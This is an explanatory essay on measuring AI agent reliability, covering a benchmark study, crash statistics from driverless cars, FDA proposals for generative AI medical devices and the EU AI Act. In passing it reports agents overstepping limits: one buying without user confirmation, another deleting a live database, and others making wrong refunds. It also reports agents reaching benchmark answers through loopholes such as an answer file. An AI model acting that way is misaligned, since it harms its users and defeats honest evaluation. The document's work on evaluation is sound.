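Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after Amazon's audit, and 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically get over 90% of the GAIA questions right.

The protocol called for five runs of each task. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those in real messages. To test robustness to changes in the environment, they renamed data fields and changed date and time formats.

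The fault test made 20% of tool calls fail, with errors such as timeouts and refused connections. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the test ran this way, the agent had to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Part of the difference between the accuracy and reliability trends comes from their scales. On the dashboard, accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even weak agents score at least 0.84 for robustness,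 and an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. A small rise in overall reliability therefore can't be compared directly with a large rise in accuracy, and the separate reliability metrics are more informative than the overall score.

Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how uneven progress was between two OpenAI models released about four months apart:

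| Metric on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With only 26 tasks, small differences such as the one in compliance mean little.

**Consistency** improved least. Princeton HAL's GAIA results imply that accuracy rose from 33.2% for GPT-5.2 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. The least accurate agent on the list, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, because it fails so regularly. Agents mostly chose the same types of action from run to run but varied the order. Their costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger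 models can find more ways to do a task.

Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and changed formats, though the gentle fault test makes this less impressive. Rewording prompts caused more trouble, with prompt robustness on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. The researchers explain that an airline request leads to only a few valid actions however a customer phrases it, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can run the wrong web search, and the error then grows with each step.

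**Predictability** improved in one respect, which is that newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, estimate their overall success rate better. They have also become somewhat better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some recent models are worse at it than earlier ones. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the highest-confidence answers raised most models' accuracy no more than keeping answers at random would have. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the exceptions, with a modest advantage. With most of these models, a shop that sent only low-confidence refunds to a clerk would therefore still miss many mistakes.

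Safety clearly improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would also worry the shop most.

In late November 2026, Princeton University's dashboard still listed the same 15 models. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, so the findings may not hold for models released since May. The dashboard also describes three ways agents could have reached GAIA's answers. In one, a folder the agent could open contained a file with the correct answer. The researchers have now closed all three.

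### Severity and the average

OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without waiting for its user to confirm, and Replit's assistant deleted a live database. An accuracy score would count each as one failure. To distinguish such failures, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the log of each run, identify any broken rules and rate how serious each violation was. Low-severity violations get a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most serious violation counts.

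The safety score is then

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

The researchers leave this score out of overall reliability because severe failures are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, behaves safely in 99 tasks out of 100, and deletes the order database in the remaining one. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including that score in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, even though no shop would want to use the agent. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

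The safety score is also an average, so it has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that makes a minor slip in four tasks out of 100 scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as the agent that wiped the database. The scale has no weight high enough for a failure that could close the business. The shop should therefore count the high-severity violations and read the log of each one.

### Whether better models make these metrics unnecessary

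Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, so improving accuracy alone may not make them reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they point out that current models are far from this on realistic tasks and that evaluators keep designing harder tasks.

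Their reply is convincing for an agent like the shop's. With an average success rate of 80%, pass^5 can range from 33% to 80%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. At 99%, the range is only 95% to 99%, so consistency gradually becomes less of a separate concern as agents become more capable. Greater capability does much less to determine how bad the remaining failures are.

A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. The researchers accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight metrics that don't suit their purpose. That is sensible, but it makes a single overall ranking less meaningful.

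The study's limits matter more to a buyer. It used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold might handle errors or retries differently. It used an AI judge, which can make mistakes, to assess safety. It also set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Counting rare failures in driverless cars

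The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in 2016 what this meant for driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher:

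3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275,000,000.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The relative margin of error after n deaths is about 1.96/√n, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over that distance at the rate they used. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Less severe crashes are more common, and the comparison for those is much clearer:

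| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three Waymo crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone could have produced a count that low even if the true average for that distance were nearly nine, but nine would still be about 84% fewer than 58.

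Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require, and anyone can download the data. It adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with existing traffic rather than with a sober, attentive driver. The analysis also combines many software releases, so it can't show whether the latest one is better or worse than the last.

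The results apply to surface streets in five US metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. In July 2026, Waymo said it was preparing to launch in cities including Denver and had begun testing a new vehicle model. The miles driven in Phoenix are useful evidence of how the cars would perform on dry streets in Denver, but not in its snowstorms.

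### Why an agent's runs add up more slowly

Waymo can add this week's miles to last week's because an injury crash counts as a failure in both weeks, the cars drive on the same kinds of street, and the company knows the distance. Rabanser and colleagues note that classical reliability engineering depends on conditions like these, in particular a clear definition of failure and a known mix of demands.

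A general agent usually has neither a fixed task nor an agreed definition of failure. It might change a flight one day and tidy a company's files the next, with different tools and different ways to cause damage. It can also reach the right result by an unsafe route, and evaluators may disagree about whether that is a failure. Pan and colleagues add that operators rarely record how much an AI system has been used, whether in hours, tasks or tool calls. Without that record, ten reported incidents could mean a failure rate of one in 100 or one in a million.

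If an agent completes 3,000 varied jobs without a failure, its failure rate on that mix of jobs is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three. If a tenth of the jobs are then replaced with a kind the agent has never done, it could fail on all of those, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate rises to just over 10% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%). The true rate will probably be much lower, because some habits carry over, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account, but the 3,000 successes can't show how much lower.

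The Princeton results suggest that reliability doesn't carry over very well from one task to another. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench and about 0.60 on GAIA, so a company that had tested it only on airline bookings would have overestimated its consistency in web research. Different scaffolds may account for part of the gap, but an agent given a new task often gets a new scaffold too.

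The shop can make its agent's record more like Waymo's by restricting the agent to refunds for online orders, with one model version and a fixed set of tools. All supervised refunds then count towards the same total. Severe failures may still be too rare to show up among those refunds, so the shop should also limit the damage they can do. If its payment software blocks any refund above $200 and caps the daily total at $2,000, those limits hold however badly the agent fails.

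## How regulators judge fitness for purpose

Anyone who sells a medical device has to tell regulators what it is for. The stated purpose determines which patients to test it on, what to compare it with and what evidence to collect. A test can establish whether an app helps adults adjust their insulin within limits their doctor has set, but not whether a language model is "safe for medicine".

### Intended use and the first clearance

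US law calls this statement the device's intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, bases its oversight on the intended use and the technology, according to a 2024 FDA paper. High-risk devices need full premarket approval. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, according to DataGuidance. A device that resembles one already on the market usually goes through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer must show that the two are substantially equivalent.

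The FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app, for insulin management through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports. Patients talk to the app, which guides them through dose changes under a plan their doctor has defined. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose while a language model handles the conversation. The FDA put the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators.

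A tester can derive most of a test plan from that purpose. The population is adults who take insulin under a doctor's plan, the natural comparison is an existing dose calculator, and the evidence must show that the app gives the dose the plan prescribes, even when a patient reports a blood sugar reading unclearly. If UpDoc were meant to advise people without such a plan, testing it would require different patients, a different comparison and new evidence.

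The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a language model, UpDoc's app, but for a narrow job in which the model doesn't choose the dose. UpDoc calls the app the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The trade publication MedTech Dive, however, wrote after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless MedTech Dive was counting only devices whose generative model does the clinical work.

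Unpacked, a telephone therapy service from the company Limbic, gives its language model much more to do. Medicare patients with depression call a voice agent for 20-minute sessions, and licensed clinicians supervise. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) explains that Unpacked is on the US market under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect much of their evidence after launch. Unpacked had no FDA authorisation as of September 2026. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail patients over 80. These exclusions reduce the harm a bad reply can do, provided that a person or an automated check identifies the patients they apply to.

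### Two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the main guidance took years to arrive after a similar 2019 paper on AI devices.

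The FDA has difficulty evaluating therapy agents because its usual methods suit devices with bounded inputs and fixed outputs. A mammography model receives a scan and returns a score, so a manufacturer can reuse the same labelled scans to test every version. A therapy agent can receive any sentence and may answer the same one differently each time. Its replies also affect what the patient says next, so Giese notes that a major update may require new sessions with real people.

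The paper's first proposal is to place each function of a device on two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts and has four levels. The medical examples below are the FDA's, except the third, which is Giese's placement of Unpacked.

| How the function acts | Medical example | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A cardiovascular risk score | Explains the return period |
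| Directs the user towards an action | Urges a patient to seek emergency care | Tells a customer to send the boots back today |
| Acts under supervision | Delivers therapy while clinicians receive safety alerts | Prepares refunds for a clerk to approve |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Pays refunds |

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Among functions that only provide information, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital ranks high. Among autonomous functions, starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke ranks above prescribing antibiotics for strep throat.

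Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for managing risk in medical devices. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one case in 100. If a supervising clinician catches four out of five of these errors, dangerous advice reaches one patient in 500 instead of one in 100.

Some of the details would affect product design. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive. Functions for patients might rank as more serious than those for clinicians, because patients can't easily check an answer. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, so a manufacturer couldn't pass by making its device extremely cautious.

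Covington notes that the grid doesn't settle whether a given function is a medical device, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but asks for worked examples. The Chamber worries that a small difference in how a company describes its device could lead to very different requirements, and that companies would then design around the boundaries instead of the risk.

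### Competency assessment

The FDA is considering an approach to pre-release testing that it compares to the training and assessment of doctors. Examiners can't test doctors on every case they will see, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctors work. The FDA would use two stages, non-clinical benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Both would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the general-purpose model inside it.

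Benchmarking would cover up to ten elements, depending on the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics lists them in four groups:

| Group | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the device's purpose when users push it; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; asking the right questions; calculating doses; communicating clearly |
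| Generalisability | Steady results across repeated runs and rewordings; similar results across groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors and stopping for a human before irreversible actions |

The manufacturer would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Anyone grading the answers, or any language model used as a grader, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

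Clinical confirmation could take five forms. In rising order of rigour, manufacturers could run the device on past patients' inputs, run it silently alongside real care, have trained actors play patients, ask independent clinicians to judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Giese argues that the first two forms don't work for conversational devices, because patients can't respond to what the device says.

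Where there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the median clinician in practice. The same device can score very differently depending on which is used. Suppose the median clinician overlooks a drug interaction in 10% of relevant cases. A device that also overlooks 10% would match the median clinician, but a panel that spots every interaction would mark it wrong in 10% of those cases.

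Limbic's published evidence shows what such an assessment can look like. In a trial that Giese describes, 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood each had a live session with either a human therapist, a language model on its own, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians, who didn't know who or what had led each session, then scored the transcripts on a scale designed for human therapists. The model averaged 4.5 inside Limbic's software and 3.2 on its own. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions passed a mark that only the top tenth of human-led sessions reached.

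The researchers also tried four language models. The models varied in quality on their own but performed similarly inside Limbic's software. This is good evidence for the FDA's view that the finished device is what should be tested. However, the trial scored single sessions with volunteers and did not measure whether anyone's depression improved.

The results for one component show why a high average isn't enough. Limbic's software uses a classifier to detect messages about suicidal thoughts or risk to others, and it had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged messages that really are risky, with sensitivity R, the share of risky messages that the classifier flags:

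F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If sensitivity and precision are equal, the classifier misses 31% of risky messages. A sensitivity of 95% with a precision of 54% gives the same F1, but the classifier then misses only 5% of risky messages, and 46% of the messages it flags are false alarms. A regulator would need both figures, because this classifier helps identify the patients whom Limbic's exclusions are meant to keep out. Limbic's other safety checks and its clinicians may catch some of the messages it misses.

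### Arguments over the comparison with doctors

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society for regulatory professionals. The comparison with doctors is attractive mainly for a practical reason: if a device can receive unlimited inputs, a regulator has to generalise from a sample of skills, and medicine has long experience of doing that with people. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of regulatory work, also likes the idea of shared benchmarks, because reviewers could compare scores between devices instead of facing a different test from each company.

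The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants manufacturers to show how well a device performs stated tasks in its intended use, where it fails and what uncertainties remain, without implying that the device has general, human-like competence. Evidence supports the objection, since exam results are less informative about models than about people.

The Chamber's and the FDA's positions are closer in practice than their wording suggests. Both list gathering patient information and recognising when a case needs escalation as tasks, and the FDA also ties its tests to the device's intended use. The approaches would differ if the FDA let a good score on shared benchmarks replace tests of the specific job. A therapy agent could do well on medical knowledge and communication and still handle a silent, tearful caller badly.

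Another objection concerns responsibility. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which predates the FDA's paper, argues that software holds no medical licence and takes on no professional duties. Passing the same exam as a doctor would not give it either. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

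Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and doubts that the new names help. Her more serious complaint is that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should specify what a device with varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, a manufacturer has no sound basis for setting a pass mark.

### Monitoring, model updates and agents

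The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift in performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar flexibility before but been reluctant to use it, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers.

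Monitoring catches a failure only after a patient has been exposed to it, so relying on monitoring makes more sense for poison ivy than for strokes. Its value also depends on who reviews the conversations. Limbic used a language model to grade 19,674 conversations, and clinicians scored 128. Even if none of those 128 had contained a dangerous reply, the clinicians could have ruled out only a rate above about 2.3%, using the rule of three for 95% confidence. The FDA asks whether software agents could do some of the monitoring, which would cover more conversations but make the result depend on the agents' accuracy.

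The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's changes to the underlying model, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would confidentially give the FDA information about training data, known failures and updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing one would not authorise the model for use in any device, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

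The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. Some agents may not be medical devices. For those that are, the FDA asks whether their ability to plan and use tools calls for extra tests and oversight.

### The EU AI Act's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. For high-risk systems, it relies on the "intended purpose", which is the use, context and conditions the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. High-risk systems include certain AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The shop's refund classifier would probably not count as high-risk.

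The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models because of what they can do. Its definition, quoted by Wang and colleagues, requires that a model show "significant generality" and perform many distinct tasks competently. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category.

| | What the provider must evaluate |
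|---|---|
| High-risk system | Performance before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose; accuracy, robustness and security; performance after release |
| General-purpose model | No prescribed task or pass mark, but the provider generally has to document its testing and the results |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The model itself, with state-of-the-art methods that include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; possible systemic risks and ways to reduce them |

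A company can move from one set of duties to the other by changing what a model is used for. If it repurposes a general-purpose chat system to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to test the system for that purpose and cannot rely on the model developer's evaluations alone.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A firm that sells a hiring tool should therefore check the amended timetable rather than the dates in the original Act.

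### Whether to regulate models or uses

Wang and colleagues think regulators should generally set rules for uses and their consequences. One model can raise different concerns in each use, from discrimination in lending to security flaws in code. These uses mostly have technical properties in common, such as the model's size or the computing power used to build it, and those are poor guides to harm. A threshold for computing power can cover a harmless climate model while excluding a misinformation bot that takes little computing power to build.

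Rules that target a technology also encourage companies to change the technology without reducing the risk. Wang and colleagues cite EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be at least as risky. An AI developer could similarly keep a model's training compute just below a regulatory threshold.

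The AI Act's rules on systemic risk rest on the argument that models themselves need testing because some dangerous uses have no provider to declare them. A company that sells a diabetes app files an intended use, but reviewing that use, or any other declared use, would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model's developer can test for this before release, which is especially important if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall them afterwards.

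Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computing thresholds are easy to verify, and that penalties after the event may be inadequate when the damage is catastrophic or irreversible. They would allow technical criteria as a last resort, but only if rules about uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. They also want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to harm. A model's advice on weapons is less dangerous if the necessary materials are hard to obtain, so controlling those materials may reduce the risk more than another test of the model would.

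There is a strong case for testing the model itself for biological weapons risk, because regulators who waited for a declared use would not act until an attack had happened. For most other harms, Wang and colleagues have the better argument, since the purpose determines what counts as an error and how much it matters. For example, a developer that finds no sign of weapons knowledge in its model has no evidence that the model can explain an insulin dose to a confused patient.
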